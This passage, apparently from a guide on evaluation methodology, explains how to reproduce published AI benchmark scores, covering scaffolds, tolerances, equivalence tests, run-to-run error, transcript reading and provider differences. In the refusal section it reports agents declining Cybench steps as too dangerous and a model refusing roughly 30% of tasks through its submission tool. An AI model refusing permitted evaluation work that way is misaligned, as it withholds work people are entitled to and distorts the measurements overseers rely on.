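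The evaluator reads the pilot transcripts for breakdowns, checking whether responses are complete, tools work and the harness extracts the right answers. The evaluator also uses the pilot's token counts to estimate the cost of the full run. To compare scores, the evaluator then runs every item in the published subset, with the same number of attempts as the published evaluation.

If a publication omits a setting, trying different values until the score matches gives only weak evidence that the implementation is correct. If each wrong combination has a 10% chance of landing close to the published score by luck, an evaluator who tries ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one false match, assuming the results are independent. It's better to choose the missing values beforehand, from the publisher's code or other work, and to record that they are guesses. If the evaluator has to search, the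 chosen settings should also reproduce the score of a second reference model that was not used in the search.

Once the reproduced score is close enough to the published one, the evaluator can adapt the set-up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how useful it is to reproduce the score first. CAIS wanted to compare models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and planned to run every model with one plain scaffold, Terminus-2. OpenAI had published scores for its GPT-5.4 models, so CAIS first reproduced them with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

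| Model, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting | OpenAI's published score | CAIS with Codex CLI | CAIS with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

The published score for GPT-5.4 nano and its score with Terminus-2 differ by 15 points, which would look like a failed reproduction without the Codex CLI run. That run shows that 14.7 of those points came with the change of scaffold. For the full GPT-5.4, the scaffold accounts for 4.2 of the 7.2 points, and the other 3.0 have some other cause. CAIS had stopped agents from finding the published fixes in the project's history or on GitHub, which might explain part of the remaining gap if OpenAI's environment still allowed it.

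CAIS compared its results for Anthropic's models directly with the published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the Terminus-2 scaffold, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Without a run on Anthropic's set-up, there is no way to tell whether the scaffold or some other difference raised the score.

Changing one setting at a time separates such effects, although the size of each effect can depend on the order of the changes. For example, increasing reasoning effort may not improve the score while a low token limit cuts off longer answers, but may add several points once the limit is raised. If two settings are likely to interact in this way, the evaluator should also test them in combination, at least on a subset of the items.

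How far to adapt the set-up depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that outputs should be scored the same way for every model, but that the best prompt or settings for generating them may differ between models. For agents, Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the most a model can do. Rerunning the reference model on the final settings lets readers trace the new system's score back to the published one.

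### Developers' own scores as references

Developers know their models best and have probably found settings that suit them, but they also have an interest in high scores. Testing can partly answer whether their reported scores make good references, and Epoch AI has done this on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best-performing one it had tested. For each model, it divided the gap between the published score and its own average score by the standard error of that average, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points. GPT-5 had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the gap was 0.55 standard errors. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral Large's published score came from another evaluator, with the company's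 endorsement, so only seven of the eight published scores were self-reported.

These results are evidence against large exaggerations, but the test would miss small ones. To count as significant, a gap had to reach about 4 points for the models with the smallest standard error and over 6 for those with the largest. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly high. OpenAI's three published scores on SWE-Bench Pro were also all higher than CAIS's reproductions. The cause could be innocent, such as better settings, or developers could have reported the best of several runs.

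An older attempt to reproduce a published score was less successful. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so the later study's test would have flagged it. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

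For a multiple-choice test, a recent score from the developer is usually a fair reference to within a few points. On agent benchmarks, the developer's score is much less useful unless the developer names a scaffold that others can run. An independent result with public logs is often better for finding faults in the harness. The developer's score is still useful because if the evaluator's run reproduces an independent score but falls well short of the developer's, both the evaluator and the independent group may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

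### Why reproduction is often impossible

Most published scores lack the details needed to reproduce them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They treated each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one record and checked whether it included a minimal set of settings. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the records. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. They also checked the agent benchmark records for the evaluation plan and its limits, and none had either.

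Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'. Part of this difference may come from the way results enter the database. Conversion software can copy settings from a harness's output, but a temperature mentioned in a footnote to a company's announcement is easily missed. Documentation may therefore be somewhat better than these figures suggest, although an evaluator would still have to search for each footnote.

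A score from a second party could partly make up for missing settings, but there rarely is one. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This looks much worse than the result of Epoch AI's GPQA study, but the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance, and the cases cover many benchmarks and set-ups.

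Developers also choose different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in 11 developers' announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for a single model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. These counts leave out model cards and technical papers, so more prior results exist than the announcements suggest. Still, an evaluator who wants a benchmark with scores from several developers has a short list to choose from, with AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench at the top.

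Sometimes a result can't be reproduced because the model is unavailable, even though the settings were recorded. Companies withdraw older models from their services, and unless the weights are public, nobody outside can run them again. Other models were never available to outsiders, which is why Epoch AI's hub has no results of its own for Google's PaLM and Gopher. Reuel and colleagues designed a format with a field for whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but the field was empty throughout their collection. An evaluator should therefore look up a provider's retirement dates before building a long-running check around one of its models.

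Other results can't be reproduced because the evaluator deliberately withheld information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends withholding dangerous material, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data. It suggests that evaluators instead describe how they built and validated the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. Evaluators can give more detail to trusted bodies such as government institutes, which could then try to reproduce the result.

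Reproduction mostly works when the records are good. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that when the *Every Eval Ever* team reran tasks from HELM, most scores agreed with the originals. However, cost limits how much can be reproduced. The team estimates that reproducing the results in its database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent evaluations, reasoning models and repeated runs.

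### Recording the comparison

ISED asks evaluators to share at least the intent of the evaluation, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The International Network adds that evaluators who refine a set-up should document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The template below combines these requests with the details needed to reproduce a result.

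| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The question that the new evaluation will answer |
| Prior result | Score, uncertainty, publisher, date, and the publisher's relationship to the model's developer |
| Reference model | Exact version, provider or weights file, and dates of the run |
| Items | Dataset version, number of items, and each exclusion with its reason |
| Settings copied | Every setting in the list above, plus the environment, with the source of each value |
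| Settings guessed | The value chosen, and why |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable gap, with the date on which the evaluator fixed it |
| Pilot | Number of items, faults found and repairs made |
| Reproduced score | Score, uncertainty, number of runs, and how failed requests counted |
| Later changes | One line for each change: what, why, and the score before and after |
| Interests | Funding, special access or other ties between the evaluator and the developer |
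| Logs | Where they are, and what the evaluator withheld |

For CAIS's test of GPT-5.4, the line under "Later changes" could read "Replaced Codex CLI with Terminus-2 so that all models use one scaffold; the score fell from 54.7% to 50.5%." Guessed settings have their own field because they are the natural things to check first if the reproduced score falls outside the tolerance.

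## Deciding how close is close enough

A model rarely gets exactly the same score twice, even with identical settings. Before the run, the evaluator therefore sets a tolerance, which is the largest gap from the published score that will count as agreement. The tolerance must be large enough to avoid false alarms but small enough to reveal real faults, so the evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

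### Two kinds of random error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of random error in a score. One is the choice of items. The benchmark's authors could have picked other questions of the same kind, and the model would have scored a little higher or lower on those. The other is the model itself, which may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If the model answers each of n items once, the variance of its score is

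(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

x is the model's long-run pass rate on an item, and σ² is the run-to-run variance of its score on that item. For items marked right or wrong, σ² is x(1 − x). Running every item K times divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged.

Someone who uses GPQA Diamond to judge how much science a model knows has to allow for question-sampling error as well as run-to-run error, because the 198 questions are only a sample of the possible questions. An implementation check usually compares two scores on the same questions. An unusually easy selection raises both scores equally, so of the two errors, only run-to-run error can cause a gap between the scores.

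In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call performance on a fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items of a similar kind "generalized accuracy". Evaluators usually calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An implementation check is about benchmark accuracy, so an evaluator who uses the standard formula will miss faults.

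### An example with 198 items

A model might always pass 140 of the 198 items, always fail 30, and pass each of the other 28 half the time. Its average score would be (140 + 14)/198, or 77.8%.

The usual binomial formula gives one run a standard error of √(0.778 × 0.222/198), or 2.95 points. For the difference between two runs, the evaluator multiplies this by √2, and then by 1.96 to cover 95% of chance differences. The result is 8.2 points.

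But only 28 items can change between runs. The number of correct answers has a variance of 28 × 0.25 = 7, so its standard deviation is 2.65 items, or 1.34 points. Multiplying by √2 and 1.96 again gives 3.7 points.

If a fault lowers the score by 5 points, the observed gap will vary around 5. An evaluator with one run on each side would catch the fault about 75% of the time with the 3.7-point limit and about 5% of the time with the 8.2-point limit.

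The same problem affects Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. The comparison used standard errors of 2.0 points or more. Even a model with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly would have a run-to-run standard error of only 0.9 points over 16 runs, so most of Epoch AI's figure must be error from the choice of items. The published scores have run-to-run error too. If a published score came from one run on the same items, and the model's scores varied as little between runs as those in the example, a gap of 2.7 points would be significant. Llama 4 Maverick's gap was 2.8 points, so the finding that no developer's score differed significantly is weaker than it looks.

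### Measuring the run-to-run error

The binomial formula would give the correct run-to-run error if the model had the same 77.8% chance of passing every item. Real models vary less between runs than the formula predicts, but how much less differs widely. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes five runs of OpenAI's Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. Astra passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. These results imply a run-to-run error of about 1.3 points, compared with 4.7 from the binomial formula. Results were less stable in *AgentLens* (2026), where five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose such variation, passed 15 of 32 cases every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16.

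The average score does not show how consistent a model's answers are from run to run. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on questions about small tables but often changed their answers on questions about logical fallacies.

To measure the error, the evaluator runs every item K times and records its pass rate p. The estimated variance for an item is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). Adding these variances over all items, taking the square root and dividing by the number of items gives the standard deviation of a single run's score. This estimate is much more precise than one based on the spread of a few total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 items, each with a 50% chance of passing, and found that the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance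 of the item-level estimate.

The item-level method assumes that chance affects each item separately. If a server fails for ten minutes, it may spoil every task running then, and the total scores will vary more than the formula predicts. So it's worth comparing the two estimates, even though the one from totals is rough.

Scores still vary from run to run when the temperature is set to zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result and occasionally lead the model to choose a different word. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) that this order can depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch. Agents take many steps, which gives small differences more chances to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks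 for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs, even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two sound runs can differ by 4.2 points.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Evaluators often report that two scores agree when a test finds no significant difference between them. But a small or noisy test rarely finds a significant difference even if the implementation is faulty, so evaluators who test less are more likely to get the agreement they want.

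An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and asks whether the data rule that out. The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST, because it tests separately whether the new score is too low and whether it is too high. The steps are:

1. Fix the tolerance, m.
2. Run the model K times and find the gap, d, between the average and the published score.
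3. Estimate s, the standard deviation of one run, from the item-level results.
4. Calculate the standard error of the gap, s × √(1/K + 1/J), where J is the number of runs behind the published score.
5. Calculate the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 standard errors. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, one for each test.
6. If the whole interval lies between −m and m, the scores agree within the tolerance. If it lies wholly outside, they don't. If it crosses a limit, the result is undecided.

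For the model in the example, s is 1.34 points. With 16 runs against one published run, the standard error is 1.38 points. If the tolerance is 3 points and the observed gap is 0.5, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 2.8, so the scores agree within the tolerance.

That result was partly luck. With this standard error, the observed gap must be smaller than about 0.7 points to pass, and even a faultless set-up passes only 41% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs.

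| Evaluator's runs | Runs behind the published score | 90% interval, in points | Chance that a faultless set-up passes at a tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Gap ± 3.1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | Gap ± 2.5 | 28% |
| 16 | 1 | Gap ± 2.3 | 41% |
| 4 | 4 | Gap ± 1.6 | 87% |
| 16 | 16 | Gap ± 0.8 | Over 99% |

With one run on each side, the interval is wider than the tolerance, so even identical scores would not show agreement. If the published score came from a single run, extra runs by the evaluator soon stop helping because the error in that score remains. Even with unlimited runs by the evaluator, the chance of passing would reach only 45%. A prior result with four runs is therefore much more useful than one with a single run, and an undecided result against a single published run is not a reason to suspect the set-up.

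On agent benchmarks, halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

More runs would help less if the evaluator were comparing two different models. In Miller's example with 198 items, raising the number of answers per item from one to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items, which may happen to suit one model better than the other. If both scores come from the same model on the same items, the term for item choice drops out of Miller's formula, and the same increase in answers cuts the detectable difference from 11.5 to 3.6 points.

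### Choosing the tolerance

Statistics can show whether a tolerance is achievable, but the right tolerance depends on how the evaluator will use the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a tolerance of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar scores were equivalent, because 30 to 48 points separated those models from a second group. It also reported results at 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on that choice. *NOLLI* (2026) allowed 10 points between the English and Korean versions of its puzzles. Four models showed statistically significant differences, but these were at most 4.8 points, so all four still counted as performing equally well in both languages.

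The tolerance should be smaller than the smallest difference that would change the final conclusion. For example, a tolerance of 5 or 10 points would be useless to an evaluator comparing two models that are 4 points apart. If the available runs can't support a small enough tolerance, reporting the check as undecided is better than widening the tolerance afterwards.

In at least one related field, model compression, evaluators seem to rarely state a tolerance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and found none for which the evaluators had declared a numerical margin in advance.

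Singh also calculates how many items such a claim needs. For GPQA, with a margin of 2 points, the typical figure is 749, which is meant to give two truly equal models an 80% chance of passing. But the formula seems to account for failure in only one direction. The measured difference between equal models can fall outside the margin in either direction, so 749 items give them a 60% chance of passing, and an 80% chance would take about 1,040.

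### Comparing results item by item

If the earlier evaluator published a result for every item, the new evaluator can count the items on which the two runs disagree. In the example, two sound runs will disagree on about 14 items, half of the 28 uncertain ones, with about seven changing from pass to fail and seven from fail to pass. A fault that turns ten reliable passes into failures would typically raise the first number to 17 and leave the second at seven. Without a fault, the probability of a split at least that lopsided toward failure is about 3%.

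This calculation is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the runs disagree. It needs one run on each side, and Kübler and colleagues provide a script that applies it to results from the LM Evaluation Harness. A two-sided version is safer for an implementation check, since some faults, such as a lenient grader, raise the score. The two-sided p-value for the same split is about 6%, so one run per side would leave it uncertain whether this fault is real.

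Some disagreement between runs is normal. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 items, 1.31% of the items switched between right and wrong, but the total score moved by only 0.02 points. Changes of hardware or serving software that should have made no difference altered the results on up to 2.8% of the items.

An unusually large number of disagreements is a warning even if they cancel out in the total score. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but on an average run they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. In an implementation check, the evaluator can compare the number of disagreements with the number between two of their own runs. The faulty harness described earlier, which lost 40 correct answers and passed 40 wrong ones, would leave the total unchanged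 but produce far more disagreements than a rerun.

Repeated runs also make individual items informative. If the model passed an item in all 16 published runs and failed it in all 16 new ones, chance is not a plausible explanation, even if the effect on the average score is tiny.

### When the number of runs is unknown

Many publications don't give the number of runs behind a score. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on agents use a single run per task, so one is a reasonable guess. Assuming one run is also cautious for an equivalence test, because it gives the widest interval.

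The guess about the number of published runs can decide the outcome. The evaluator in the example might have 16 runs and find a gap of 2 points, with a tolerance of 3. Assuming one published run, the interval is −0.3 to 4.3, which extends past the tolerance, so the result is undecided. Assuming 16 published runs, the interval is 1.2 to 2.8, so the scores agree within the tolerance, although there is clearly some real difference between the set-ups. The evaluator should report both intervals if they lead to different conclusions. Neither is valid if the publisher chose the best of several runs, because the published score is then too high on average.

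### What five items can show

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for an exploratory set, which is too few to reveal most faults. For instance, if a serving fault lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the model will still get at least three out of five items right half the time.

The standard error formula is also unreliable on so few items. If a model answers all five correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the 95% Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, runs from 57% to 100%. For four correct answers out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%, which includes both the healthy model and the degraded one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations, reported in *Position*, that the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the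 time even with 100 items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

A pilot of 20 items is enough to detect a collapse from 80% to 50%. If the evaluator investigates whenever the model gets 12 or fewer right, they will catch the degraded model 87% of the time and raise a false alarm 3% of the time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 420 items, more than twice as many as GPQA Diamond contains.

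A pilot brings back the error from the choice of items. Five randomly chosen items may be much easier than the full set, so the published average is a poor guide to what the model should score on them. If item-level results are available, the evaluator should compare the pilot with the published results for the same items. Otherwise, it is better to compare on the items that the Network's procedure sets aside for tuning. These make up 70 to 80% of the full set, or about 140 to 160 items on GPQA Diamond, and the evaluator can run all of them with the published settings before starting to tune.

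### Items that share a source

A pilot provides less information than its size suggests if many of its items are related. If a passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to miss several questions about it. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

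This matters when the evaluator runs only some of the items or generates new ones, but not when both runs use every item, because the passages are then the same. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that turns each question into a template and changes the details to make many variants. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

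Survey statisticians use the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ for the factor by which grouping increases the variance, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The correlation is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, so 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

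Evaluators can't reliably correct for this afterwards if a pilot has only a few sources. Qiu resampled whole projects to calculate 95% intervals for the SWE-bench scores. With two projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Spreading the pilot over many sources avoids most of the problem. If that is impossible, the evaluator can estimate ρ from other systems' published results. Qiu found that three earlier SWE-bench submissions worked nearly as well for this as ten.

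### False alarms over many checks

If an evaluator checks 20 reproduced scores against the published ones, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the checks are independent. Chance alone would produce an average of one significant gap in 20 checks.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the limit in the example rises from 3.7 to 5.7 points. The chance of catching a 5-point fault falls from 75% to about 35%. The Holm method, which *NOLLI* used, lowers that chance a little less. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

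Kübler and colleagues look for faults that affect several benchmarks by pooling the item-level disagreements from all of them into one test, so that small drops in the same direction add up. They also run a test for a large drop on a single benchmark and a third that combines the separate results, and they flag a model if any of the three is significant at 5%. The total false-alarm rate can therefore be as high as 15%. The drop they highlight, 0.3 points for a version of Llama-3.3 70B, depends on this rule. Its strongest result was significant at 2.5%, but not at the roughly 1.7% threshold that comes from dividing 5% by three.

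Rerunning a suspicious check often takes less work than correcting all 20, but it is less conclusive than it seems. The new run has fresh random error, while the published score has the same error as before. If each side has one run and an unlucky published score caused the alarm, the rerun is likely to show a gap again. In the example, a second run will repeat a false alarm about 18% of the time, compared with 5% if the two comparisons were independent.

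Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. With four runs on each side, a correct set-up passes any one check in the example 87% of the time, but passes all 20 less than 10% of the time. An evaluator who requires every benchmark to agree within the tolerance therefore needs to either do more runs per benchmark or decide beforehand how many inconclusive results to accept.

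## Finding the cause when results do not match

When a score falls outside the tolerance, the cause may lie in the evaluator's set-up, in the published set-up or in the benchmark itself. Four steps narrow it down, starting with those that need only stored outputs:

1. Count the errors, refusals, cut-off responses and unreadable answers.
2. Compare the two runs item by item.
3. Read the transcripts of items on which the runs disagree.
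4. Swap one component at a time (data, prompt, scorer, model access) until the gap moves.

Checking in this order takes little effort, and it also reduces the risk that a prompt change will close the gap by luck and leave the real fault in place.

### Missing answers

Most harnesses mark a failed request, a refusal or a cut-off response as wrong, so all of these look like a lack of ability. The same happens when the model answers but the harness can't extract the answer.

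Suppose the harness can't parse a share u of the responses and marks them wrong, although they are right as often as the others. A model with true accuracy a then scores (1 − u) × a. With a = 80% and u = 40%, the score is 48%, which is well above chance on a four-option test and would be an ordinary result for a weaker model. If the extraction code instead picks a random letter when it finds none, the score is 58%, which looks even more normal. Parsing failures can also change rankings. With unparsed responses marked wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 60% and 5% unparsed responses would score 57%, higher than the 80% model's 48%.

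Dividing the 48% score by the 60% of responses that were readable gives 80%, but this estimates the true accuracy only if unreadable responses are correct as often as readable ones. That may not hold, because long responses are the most likely to hit a token limit and often come from hard items. Without that assumption, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. It's better to repair the extraction code and rescore the stored outputs, which takes no new model calls. Responses that were cut off need a new run with a higher token limit.

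Refusals are hard to count. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe an unexpectedly low score on Cybench in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Their agent had attempted each of the benchmark's 40 computer-security challenges ten times, and in some low-scoring transcripts it had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. The researchers searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in many other ways, and the wording changed between model generations. A keyword search can therefore find examples of refusals quickly, but it is a poor measure of how common they are.

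A refusal can look like a completed attempt. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks, so counting missing submissions would not have revealed these refusals. A refusal should count as a failure if a buyer wants to know how often the product does the job, but not if a regulator wants to know what the model is able to do.

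### Comparing items and reading transcripts

If item-level results are available for both runs, the pattern of disagreements often suggests where to look. Extra failures in one subject or software project suggest a fault in the data or the environment. Failures on the items with the longest outputs suggest a token limit, and failures close together in time suggest an overloaded server. Disagreements scattered evenly in both directions are probably ordinary run-to-run variation.

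The evaluator then reads transcripts of the disputed items, along with some on which the runs agree, because agents make mistakes in successful runs too. A tool error that appears in 40% of failed transcripts does not seem to explain the failures if it also appears in 40% of successful ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend counting each behaviour separately for passes and failures before drawing any conclusion about the score. They also warn that an incomplete log can make an analysis fail. A reader needs every instruction the agent received to decide whether it broke the rules, and the grader's input, decision and verdict to find a grading fault.

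If item-level results from the other run aren't available, Dubois and colleagues' sampling advice is a good substitute. They suggest reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, runs that nearly reached the step limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Transcripts reveal faults that the task files don't. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing agent on eight benchmarks with and without transcripts. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with the transcripts also counted as major when it read the task files alone.

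Agent transcripts can be too long for people to read in full, so evaluators increasingly use language models as scanners. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four faults: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They compared the scanners with human judgements on 742 transcripts. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers had trouble finding unaided. They missed other problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks, faults and scanning models. The people who judged the 742 transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have made their judgements agree with it more often.

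Mohl and colleagues also calculated that ruling out a fault that affects at least 5% of transcripts takes about 75 clean transcripts for a human reader who notices 80% of cases, and about 120 for a scanner that notices 50%. The human reader would notice the fault in 4% of transcripts (0.05 × 0.8), so the chance of missing it in all 75 is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. These figures apply only if the transcripts are independent. Many faults are specific to a particular task, so 75 attempts spread over 15 tasks provide much less assurance than one attempt at each of 75 tasks.

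### Swapping one component at a time

If the transcripts don't explain the gap, the evaluator changes one component at a time to match the other set-up and checks whether the gap changes. The evaluator starts with the scorer, because the other side's scorer can be run on stored outputs. If the other side has published its outputs, the evaluator's own scorer should also give them the published score. Next, the evaluator can switch to the other side's exact items, then its exact prompt text, and finally its model provider. If the gap returns to its earlier size when the evaluator restores the original component, the change is less likely to have been luck.

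A well-known case from 2023 shows how such a search works and what it can leave unsettled. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains how the company traced the difference. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the benchmark's original code. Hugging Face ran both, along with HELM, on the same eight models.

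All three used the same questions and put five solved examples in the prompt, but they obtained the model's answer differently:

- The original code looked at the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, and took the highest. It ignored every other token, even if the model would really have written something else.
- HELM took the token that the model would actually generate and compared it with the correct letter. Any token other than that letter was wrong.
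- EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of four whole answers, each made up of the letter and the full text of the option.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI | EleutherAI minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% | −14.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% | −12.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% | −3.1 |
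| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% | −0.9 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% | +7.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | +9.6 |

EleutherAI's method lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones. It also put Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B, although LLaMA 65B scored almost 8 points higher than Falcon 40B under the original code.

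Hugging Face printed the three prompts side by side, then compared how each program turned the model's probabilities into an answer. The prompts differed slightly. HELM and EleutherAI both put "Question:" before the question, but HELM's scores stayed close to the original ones, so that word can't explain the gap. EleutherAI's prompt also left out the line naming the subject and added "Choices:". Because EleutherAI's scoring rule differed from the original too, the comparison doesn't strictly separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring rule.

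The scoring rule is still the more likely cause. The three weakest models scored close to chance (25%) when they had to choose a letter, and a model that can't reliably match letters to options may still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer. Contributors later changed EleutherAI's harness to work like the original code, and its scores then matched. Running EleutherAI's old prompt with letter-only scoring would have settled the question.

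None of the three programs had a bug in the usual sense. But someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B, tested it with EleutherAI's harness and compared the score with the one in Meta's paper would have concluded that the training had failed.

### One model, many providers

If the items, prompt and scorer all match, the remaining possible cause is how the model was accessed. This problem is especially likely with open models because many companies serve the same weights. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. Epoch AI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, shows accuracy of around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the two worst, Mancer and AtlasCloud.

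Much of the difference between providers' scores came from technical problems rather than the quality of the model's answers. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete text, or applied a lower token limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed, so the chart measures reliability as well as accuracy. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain in the scores on its own hub. Results also depended on the connection. Fireworks was among the best providers when Epoch AI connected to it directly, but it returned errors and cut-off responses through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers.

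Epoch AI also found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Reproducing an old model's score through a provider therefore doesn't show that the provider serves a new model properly.

Even the format of the requests can affect scores. The AI developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate. One plausible cause is that some software drops the model's earlier reasoning between turns, which would lower scores most on long conversations. The figure comes from a company promoting its own interface, but an evaluator can check the claim by running the same items through both.

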